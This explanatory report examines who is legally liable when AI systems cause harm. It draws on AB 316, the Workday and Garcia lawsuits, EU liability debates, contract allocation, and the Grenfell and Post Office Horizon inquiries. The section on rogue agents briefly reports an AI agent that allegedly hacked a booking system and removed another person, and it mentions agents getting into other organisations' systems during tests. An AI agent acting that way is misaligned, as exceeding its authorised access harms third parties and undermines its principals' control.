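Outsiders can't judge a developer's choice of data without knowing what it chose. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Singhal objects that enforcement still depends on the developer's own account.

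Even an accurate summary has limited use in a case like the clinic's. An investigator might learn from it that the developer used a large web crawl or a collection of medical texts, and so which compilers to question. The summary would not establish that a particular page was in the data, let alone that the page affected the dose. A search like OLMoTrace's requires the full text of the training data.

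Singhal describes two checks that don't rely on the developer's word. Dataset inference uses statistics to estimate whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset. Canary tokens are distinctive markers that data owners put in their material to detect unauthorised use. Neither can prove that a summary is complete.

Publishing all the training data would allow much better checks, but the OLMoTrace paper acknowledges that its tool can make copyrighted, personal and toxic material easier to find. Giving a regulator or a court's expert confidential access to the data would avoid much of that problem. Such access would work only if the developer had kept an exact copy of the data, which is separate from keeping logs of the system in use.

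## Who answers for AI harm under present law and contracts?

The injured patient can sue the companies that built and used the assistant even if nobody can trace the wrong dose to a particular web page. The claim would usually fall under tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from those who wrongfully caused the injury. If the patient wins, the companies' contracts with one another help determine which of them bears the cost.

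### What the patient would have to prove

In a negligence claim, the patient must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss the law compensates. In a product liability claim, the patient must show that a product was defective, rather than that someone was careless. Each step is harder to prove when several companies contributed.

The clinic clearly owed its patient a duty. The developer never dealt with the patient and could argue that it supplied a general tool without knowing that anyone would use it for doses. California law starts from a broad duty, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) summarises as responsibility for injuries people cause through a lack of ordinary care.

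To prove a breach, the patient needs a standard to judge the defendant by. Law professor Ryan Calo expects that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, but the norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Each party can also use the others' checks to excuse its own omission. The vendor might say it was reasonable to skip a dose check because a clinician reads every note, and the clinician might say it was reasonable to trust medical software.

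Causation may be the hardest step. In a civil case, the patient usually has to show that better care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose that the developer's filter, the vendor's dose check and a careful look by the clinician would each have had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching the error. Together they would have had a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). But each check alone would have had less than a 50 per cent chance, so each defendant can argue that its own care would probably have made no difference. Some courts relax the rule in cases like this, but the patient can't rely on that.

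Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, adds that opaque models with unpredictable failures challenge the law on causation and foreseeability. But courts don't always need to look inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might similarly infer from a note with ten times the normal dose that somebody was careless, but not whether it was the developer, the vendor or the clinician.

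Unlike patients, who know they were injured, rejected job applicants often don't know that an employer used AI. Experts quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cite this lack of awareness as one reason there are few lawsuits over hiring software.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

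In the clinic case, the developer could not argue that the model produced the dose on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this error, that the vendor should have checked doses, or that the clinician approved the note without reading it. AB 316 therefore addresses something like Matthias's responsibility gap but does little about the problem of many hands, since the defendants can still blame one another. It is also unclear whether a company that only supplied training data "developed" the system.

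The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Even the bill's supporters had no example of a defendant who had won with the argument it forbids. The California Senate Rules Committee cites Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the customer should have followed a link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. AB 316 would rule out the first argument but not the second, which blames the user.

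Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which argued that the discrimination laws don't cover it because it is a software vendor, not an employer.

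On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting.

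At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer who didn't know would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, Lin wrote, it appeared that "no party would be liable". She considered this the gap that the rule on agents exists to close.

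Lin also said that a spreadsheet's maker is not an agent of an employer who uses the program to sort applicants by birth date and drops everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. She dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, but she let him pursue the claim that its software had a discriminatory effect. At this stage she had to assume his allegations were true.

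In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with claims that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, Claims Journal reports. Workday denies the allegations.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse permission for wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers decide whom to reject, that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer switches these on and configures them. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.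 It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used the features as from nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison is weak evidence either way, because even a fair employer rejects most applicants, and the comparison doesn't show whether rejection rates differ between groups.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, applicants may have to prove their cases one at a time, which few could afford to do over one lost job. Having many contributors would then protect Workday, even though the court has accepted that it could be liable. Mobley's victory may not help the clinic's patient because it depends on the wording of employment laws.

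### A chatbot app as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is closer to the clinic case because it concerns physical harm and two companies in the same supply chain. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its Character.AI chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that the underlying model originated there and that Google supplied technology and computing power. On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one of her claims and let the others proceed.

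The court held that the app is a product when the alleged defect lies in its design, but not when it lies in the ideas or expressions within the app, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains. This distinction could cause trouble for the patient, because a wrong dose looks like content. The patient would do better to argue that the design was defective because it lacked a dose check. The court also said it was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the model's output as speech under the First Amendment. Treating it as speech could have protected the companies.

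Garcia could hold Google liable as a component maker by showing either that the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or that Google had substantially participated in building it into the app and that this made the app defective. The court found that she had alleged enough, given the close involvement she attributed to Google. A developer that sells the same model to every customer through a standard API might avoid liability on the second ground. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

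Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so nobody has had to prove the allegations at trial. The ruling therefore shows only what a victim can plead. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early victories like this one might offer "false hope" for such lawsuits in the long run. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). For anyone suing a small AI company, having a second defendant with money can matter more than having a strong claim against the first.

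### Google's summaries as Google's own words

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google had argued that users could check the facts for themselves and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

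A company that runs an ordinary search engine can say that it only points to what others have written. Schneier, a security researcher, argues that an AI summary is different because it rewrites other people's words, so the company is acting as a publisher. On this view, Google can't shift responsibility to the websites it drew on or to the reader. But Google both makes the model and runs the search engine, so the ruling doesn't settle how responsibility would be shared if one company made the model and another ran the search engine.

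Schneier allows that the ruling might not survive, but if it does, the stakes for Google are high. He combines an error rate of about 10 per cent with more than 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high if some searches produce no summary, and most errors harm nobody, but even a tiny fraction of it would mean a lot of claims. A Canadian musician is already suing in Ontario because a summary falsely called him a sex offender.

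### How contracts move the loss

A contract between the developer and the vendor cannot take away the rights of a patient who never signed it, but it can decide which of the two companies ultimately pays for the harm. In a disclaimer, the seller declines to promise that the product will be accurate or fit for a purpose. A cap limits what the seller will pay, often to the fees the customer paid over some period. An indemnity requires one company to repay another for claims by outsiders.

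Suppose a court orders the developer, the vendor and the clinic each to pay a third of the patient's loss of 1,000, but the vendor has agreed to indemnify the developer. The vendor then pays 667, the clinic 333 and the developer nothing. In the earlier calculation, each party took one unit of care for every 100 it stood to lose, so the vendor would now take 6.67 units, the clinic 3.33 and the developer none. The total is still ten units, so the risk to the patient is unchanged. The total cost rises from 317 to 328, because the vendor now takes care that it and the developer could have shared at lower cost. If the vendor's contract with the clinic also makes the clinic cover the vendor's share, the clinic takes all ten units and the total cost is 350.

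Companies with equal bargaining power might avoid this by paying the developer to filter its data properly, but Cobbe and colleagues point out that a small vendor often has to accept the developer's standard terms. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, an unsigned online guide for lawyers, says technology contracts typically put the risk on customers rather than suppliers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should carry all of that risk.

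When an AI agent makes a mistake, terms like these can leave the customer with nearly the whole loss. For example, a clinic might pay 20 a month for a purchasing agent that orders 5,000 worth of the wrong medicine. If the clinic agreed that the agent's orders count as its own, it owes the pharmacy 5,000. If the agent's supplier has capped its liability at twelve months' fees, the clinic can recover at most 240. Schneier raises the same problem about the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI plan to build, asking whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want.

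A contract cannot always protect a company from liability. English law, for example, does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. An indemnity also works only if the company that gave it can pay, so a developer may have to cover its own share if the vendor goes bankrupt.

### Could an AI agent's act leave nobody liable?

Lawyers disagree about whether this leaves a gap in the law. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the harm. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* similarly treats the *Garcia* ruling as a sign that courts can deal with AI harm without new doctrines. A victim may also be able to sue several companies, such as the model's developer, its cloud host and the business that deployed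 it, and some of these are among the richest in the world.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also favours using liability to control AI. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues against Kevin Frazier, who thinks it premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI are so new. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil adds that harm from AI is likely to be fairly easy to trace to particular systems and the companies behind them. But he complains that present law doesn't reach far enough. In an interview described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, he said agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

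An incident in Australia shows how this might happen. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. If the same thing happened in the United States, the main hacking law would require proof of intent, which would be hard to establish because the man asked only for a place and the agent chose the method itself. A negligence claim against the developer would fail if the developer had tested the agent with reasonable care. If a human assistant had hacked the system at work, the employer might have to pay even without being careless. That rule does not apply to an AI system, because it is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong.

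*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a harder version, in which one agent divides a task among thousands of others and nobody can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. Three Harvard researchers compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. A city's advice chatbot is like a small dog with a known owner, who must pay for the damage. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is like a fox. Dangerous agents that no identifiable person controls are like wolves, and regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable for them.

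*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's argument is strong for harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Negligence law leaves that loss with the victim, as it does after many ordinary accidents, but people are less likely to accept this when a company would have had to pay if an employee had done the same thing. In the clinic case, the patient would have difficulty proving who was careless, and new duties for developers would not solve this unless they also changed what the patient has to prove.

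### Lawsuits or new rules?

The US administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, which Calo does not expect courts to impose. The administration's plan therefore relies on the threat of liability that courts may not impose under current law. Some members of Congress have proposed bills to make developers liable in more cases.

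In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about risky AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. This could have helped the patient in the clinic case with the two hardest tasks, getting the companies' records and proving causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. A separate Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers defective software.

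On 22 October 2026, the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split in the European Parliament over the withdrawal of AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative, and the manufacturer pays. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act.

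The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, took the same view as Kokalari at a summit in Dublin that month, but the disagreement doesn't entirely follow party lines. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, is among those who see gaps in the law after AI agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, and those powers took effect for general-purpose models in August 2026. A fine may make a developer more careful, but it doesn't compensate the injured patient.

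## What do accountability failures in other organisations show?

Few lawsuits over AI have reached a verdict, so the best-documented failures of shared responsibility come from other fields. Two British public inquiries are especially useful because they could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. One examined a fire that spread over the outside of a tower block, and the other accounting software that led to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

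### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, explains how the panels got there.

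The client was the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which ran the council's housing. It hired Rydon as main contractor, and Rydon hired Harley to design and install the cladding. Each party relied on somebody else to check that the cladding was safe:

| Party | Its job | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Studio E | Architect | Rydon, which it thought had taken over responsibility for materials |
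| Rydon | Main contractor, answerable to the client for the whole design | Studio E and Harley to lead the design, and the council to catch defects |
| Harley | Cladding design and installation | Studio E to check its drawings, and the council after that |
| Council's building control department | Checking the plans against the building regulations | The panels' certificate |

The certificate came from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products. On 23 April 2014, a saleswoman for Arconic, the panels' manufacturer, sent it to Harley. Harley immediately forwarded it to Rydon, which sent it to Studio E the same day. Anyone who read it closely could have learned that the panels also came with a fire-retardant core, and that only this version had passed both fire tests mentioned in the certificate. None of the three companies read it closely. Studio E's architect never read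 the section on fire. A Harley director had read the certificate in 2008, for another building, and didn't study it again. The council's officer didn't look past the first page.

The same thing happened to the fire strategy. Exova, a firm of fire engineers, wrote that the refurbishment would have no adverse effect on the spread of fire over the outside of the building and that a future version of its report would confirm this, but it never produced that version. Minutes of a meeting in April 2014 wrongly recorded the strategy as complete. A Rydon manager read the report twice without noticing that the confirmation was missing. He also promised at several meetings to contact Exova about further work, but never did.

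In November 2014, the TMO's project manager emailed Rydon to ask how well the new cladding resisted fire. She mentioned Lakanal House, a London block where six people had died in a fire in 2009. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no record of a reply. The Rydon manager said he would normally have forwarded such a question to the designers, but there is no record that he did. The TMO's project manager didn't follow up.

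Even checks that took place could give false comfort. Harley's drawings of the windows left out cavity barriers, strips that stop fire from spreading through the gap behind the panels. Studio E reviewed the drawings and stamped them as conforming to the "design intent". Studio E meant only that the building would look right, but Harley assumed that it was checking the drawings against the regulations. Rydon and Harley had both worked on a block in Camden where barriers around the windows helped to contain a fire in 2012, but both forgot the lesson.

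Responsibility was also unclear inside Harley, which suggests that this kind of failure can happen within a single company. Harley's managing director and its project manager for the tower both thought the design manager was making sure the drawings complied with the regulations. The design manager said that supervising the designs wasn't his job and that the architect approved them. The designer assumed that someone else had thought about compliance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised Rydon for never drawing up a matrix of responsibilities, a table showing which company had to make each decision.

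### What else went wrong at Grenfell?

Shared responsibility was only one cause. The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers. It concluded that Arconic had hidden from the market since 2005 how dangerous its panels were when bent into a box shape called a cassette, and that Celotex and Kingspan had misled customers about their insulation. Arconic denies that it misled anyone. A matrix of responsibilities would not have revealed test results that a manufacturer was hiding.

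Regulation was weak too. In a test for the government in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. The government kept the results confidential and didn't tighten the rules. Its guidance on cladding referred to a fire rating called Class 0, which several people on the project wrongly took as proof that the panels were safe.

Before Rydon won the contract, it needed to cut just over £1 million from the cost, because the TMO wanted to save about £800,000 and Rydon had made a £212,000 mistake in its own estimate. Harley told Rydon that riveted aluminium panels would save £576,973, about 15 per cent of Harley's price. Rydon told the TMO that the saving was £376,175, and Rydon's managers accepted that they had meant to keep the difference. This explains why Rydon preferred these panels, but not why nobody asked how they burned. It is also a case of one company using private information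 against another.

The strongest evidence that shared responsibility mattered in its own right is that all three companies had a warning and left it to one another to read. Rydon also decided not to hire a fire engineer, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought this was probably because it saw no need for one to protect its own interests. A company that expects others to answer for a danger has little reason to pay for advice about it, much as Holmström's theorem would predict. But many of Rydon's staff didn't know that different kinds of panel existed, so clear duties would have helped only if Rydon had also employed people able to carry them out.

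### Nine years without a charge

When the companies first gave evidence about the Grenfell Tower refurbishment in 2020, the inquiry's lead lawyer complained that each of them described the disaster as "someone else's fault", according to Construction Enquirer's *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing* (2020). Harley's statement, quoted in The Construction Index's *Grenfell team dives into blame game*, said that the architect, the main contractor, the fire consultants, the manufacturers, the suppliers and building control had also raised no concern about the materials. This was largely accurate, but it was a poor excuse because every party Harley listed could have said the same about the others.

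On 30 September 2026, police asked prosecutors to consider charges over the Grenfell fire, including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter (The Star, *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, 2026). The files cover 54 people and 20 organisations, and the possible offences also include fraud and misconduct in public office (Hits Radio, *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*). The housing ministry and the council are among the organisations (Designing Buildings, *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS*, 2026). Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges before the fire's tenth anniversary on 14 June 2027.

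Lawyers who spoke to Law360 expect Grenfell prosecutions to be difficult because there are many potential defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex (*Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*). One company, Studio E, may also have no money left to pay, because it went into liquidation in 2020, four years before the inquiry found that it bore a "very significant degree of responsibility" (Building Design, *Grenfell Inquiry report*).

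### The Post Office and Horizon

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract to the Post Office, a British state-owned company. From 1999, they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference. It also brought its own prosecutions for theft and false accounting.

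Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, England. He called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, lost the case in 2007, and went bankrupt when the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

Hundreds of sub-postmasters were in similar trouble. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to victims and their compensation. Some had to repay small sums, while others went to prison. The scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides, according to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). No single sub-postmaster could have matched the work of the inquiry, which by then had heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's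 *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in the Horizon software. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 claimants, that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls. The judge likened the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The court also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely, which the Post Office had repeatedly denied.

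The Post Office knew about some of these bugs. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed an error that had put dozens of branches' accounts out of balance. According to a note of the discussion, news of the error could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which branches were disputing the system's data. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence in prosecutions without mentioning bugs he knew about. The people convicted in those cases did not learn of this advice until years later.

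The inquiry's first volume concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Morning Star.

Existing transaction records didn't protect the sub-postmasters, for three reasons. First, Fujitsu held the full records, and the Post Office decided whether to request them and didn't always do so. Second, a change that Fujitsu made could look like the sub-postmaster's own work. Third, from 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the sub-postmaster was badly placed to find. Better logs would have dealt with only the second problem.

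### Was Horizon a case of shared responsibility?

Confusion over who was responsible only partly explains the Post Office Horizon scandal, and concealment explains more. Fujitsu knew most about the software's bugs, while the Post Office decided whom to sue and prosecute, so neither had to face the whole of what it was doing. During the *Bates* case, the Post Office resisted disclosing the error log partly on the ground that it belonged to Fujitsu. But the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once. It could have stopped the prosecutions by itself at any time, and by 2013 it had been told why it should.

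Weak oversight made the accountability failure worse, because the Post Office could prosecute without asking the police or the public prosecutor to review the evidence. Its financial advantage over the *Bates* claimants also mattered. They settled for £57.75 million, but the costs of the case took most of it and left them about £20,000 each.

The Post Office case is most relevant to AI because the loss fell on the wrong party. The written contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office held them liable for almost any shortfall. However carefully they counted their cash, they could not fix a fault in Fujitsu's software. The Post Office could have demanded a repair, but it recovered money from the sub-postmasters instead. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits them better than it fits the operator in the Tempe crash, who had a chance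 to prevent the death.

Parliament quashed most of the convictions with a special law in 2024, but it left out cases brought by the government's benefits department. That department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). In 2026, a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment towards compensation "immediately", as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, accepted in 2025 that the organisation had let postmasters down, but described the scandal as the result of choices that "lots of people" made over two decades.

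### Naming one person in advance

A common reform after failures like these is to decide in advance who will have to answer for future ones. Britain did this with banks after the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The resulting Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

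Anyone taking a listed senior post needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. A bank must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, much like the matrix that Rydon lacked. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, provided they can prove the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect.

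The evaluations are encouraging but weak. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority reported in 2020 that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that senior managers generally understood what they were accountable for, but many firms couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

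By mid-2025, regulators had fined only a handful of senior managers under the regime. The first was the chief executive of Barclays, who was fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case concerned his own conduct, and nobody doubted who was responsible.

The case closest to an AI supply chain involved TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. SABIS, a sister company, had built the system and was running it, with help from many subcontractors. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank supervised SABIS properly. He couldn't blame the supplier, because getting proper assurance from it was part of his job.

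It is hard to tell whether there are few cases because the threat makes managers take more care or because regulators find "reasonable steps" too difficult to disprove. The clinic example shows why the difference matters. When each party bears a third of the loss, it takes 3.33 units of care. Suppose a regulator can also fine a named manager at each company 667 after an injury, and the managers weigh this fine together with their company's share. If the fine is certain, each company acts as though it faced the full 1,000 and takes the efficient ten units. If the regulator imposes the fine after only one injury in fifty, the expected fine is 13, and care rises from 3.33 units to only 3.47.

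Real managers may care more about their reputations than this calculation allows. They may also respond by collecting paperwork to prove they took reasonable steps, which may not make the product safer. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed changes intended to halve the regime's administrative burden.

### Do required signatures make people more careful?

Making someone sign for a company's accounts is a simpler version of the same idea, and researchers can compare companies before and after such a rule. The results are mixed:

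| Study | What changed | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li (2013) | UK audit partners had to sign reports in their own names | UK companies before and after, compared with companies elsewhere | Signs of better audits, and higher fees |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2019) | US audit firms had to name the partner in a public filing | Affected audits compared with several control groups | No consistent change in audit quality or fees |
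| Hirtle (2006) | US chief executives had to swear to their accounts | Share prices of 42 banking companies around certification | Gains of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) | The same order | Share prices of companies that did and didn't certify on time | No clear difference |

In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li found that British companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation after the signature rule took effect, and that auditors issued more critical opinions. Other changes could have contributed, since the rule came in during the financial crisis, but the foreign comparison companies went through that crisis too. The American rule studied in *What's in a Name?*, by Cunningham and colleagues, was milder because it put the partner's name in a separate form instead of on the audit report. American partners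 may also have had less room to improve, because their regulator already inspected their work and investors could already sue their firms.

The two studies of chief executives concern a US order of June 2002, issued after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, that required the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Both studies measure how much investors valued the certificates, not whether executives took more care. A gain of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent would add $30 million to $60 million to the value of a $10 billion bank. Banks are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, which might explain why investors valued sworn statements from banks but not those in the broader sample.

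The most famous experiment on signatures isn't usable evidence. A 2012 paper reported that people cheated less if they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The same researchers later failed to reproduce the effect, others found signs of fabricated data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021.

A signature seems to help most when the signer controls the work and the name is visible to people who can act on it. An audit partner, for example, can order another test or refuse to sign. A signature probably does less for a clinician with two minutes for forty notes, who already signs every note but has too little time to check them.

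### Four risk roles at AI developers

The European Union has adopted a version of this reform for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and that a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibility for "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm from these models.

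The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, analyses the commitment's three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to define and allocate four responsibilities:

- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company manages risk. A board committee might do this.
- **Risk ownership** means managing the risks of particular models, for example as head of research.
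- **Support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and watching how they do, for example as chief risk officer.
- **Risk assurance** means checking independently that the whole arrangement works, as an internal auditor does.

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, in which staff take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. The European Commission report focuses on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

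Measure 8.2 addresses a weakness found in both Grenfell and the clinic example. Harley's design manager said he had no time to look at the designs because he was working on other projects, and a risk owner with no staff would be in the same position. Requiring the company to describe the four roles in its published safety framework could also prevent the kind of misunderstanding that left Harley's drawings unchecked.

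The commitment is much weaker than the Senior Managers Regime, because no regulator approves the people who fill the roles and the company pays any fines under the AI Act. Dividing responsibility among four roles can also be dangerous. Banks had a similar system before the financial crisis, in which separate staff took risks, monitored them and audited the monitoring. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought this system had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security", because it blurred responsibilities and the staff who did the checking lacked the status to challenge those who made the money. Developers can reduce this danger by giving each risk one owner with the power to delay a release, and having the other three roles check that person.

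Commitment 8 also covers only the developer's own organisation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for developers to cooperate with others along the value chain, but a risk owner at the developer has no authority over the vendor's dose check or the clinic's workload. If the vendor's template drops a decimal point, the error may have no owner.

### Do these cases apply to AI?

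Both inquiries followed disasters, and an investigator who looks hard enough at any disaster will find misunderstandings, so these cases can't show how often shared responsibility causes harm. Hundreds of companies contribute to an airliner, yet airliners rarely crash. Aviation has demanding certification, a duty to report faults, and independent investigators who can examine every company involved, so the number of contributors doesn't by itself determine whether a product is safe.

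Responsibility was in some ways easier to track at Grenfell than in an AI supply chain. Rydon was contractually responsible for the whole design, and the main parties attended meetings together and copied one another into emails. The clinic's supply chain has no main contractor, and the clinic's staff have probably never spoken to anyone at the developer. If companies that attended the same meetings could each assume that another had checked the panels, companies that never meet could make a similar assumption even more easily.

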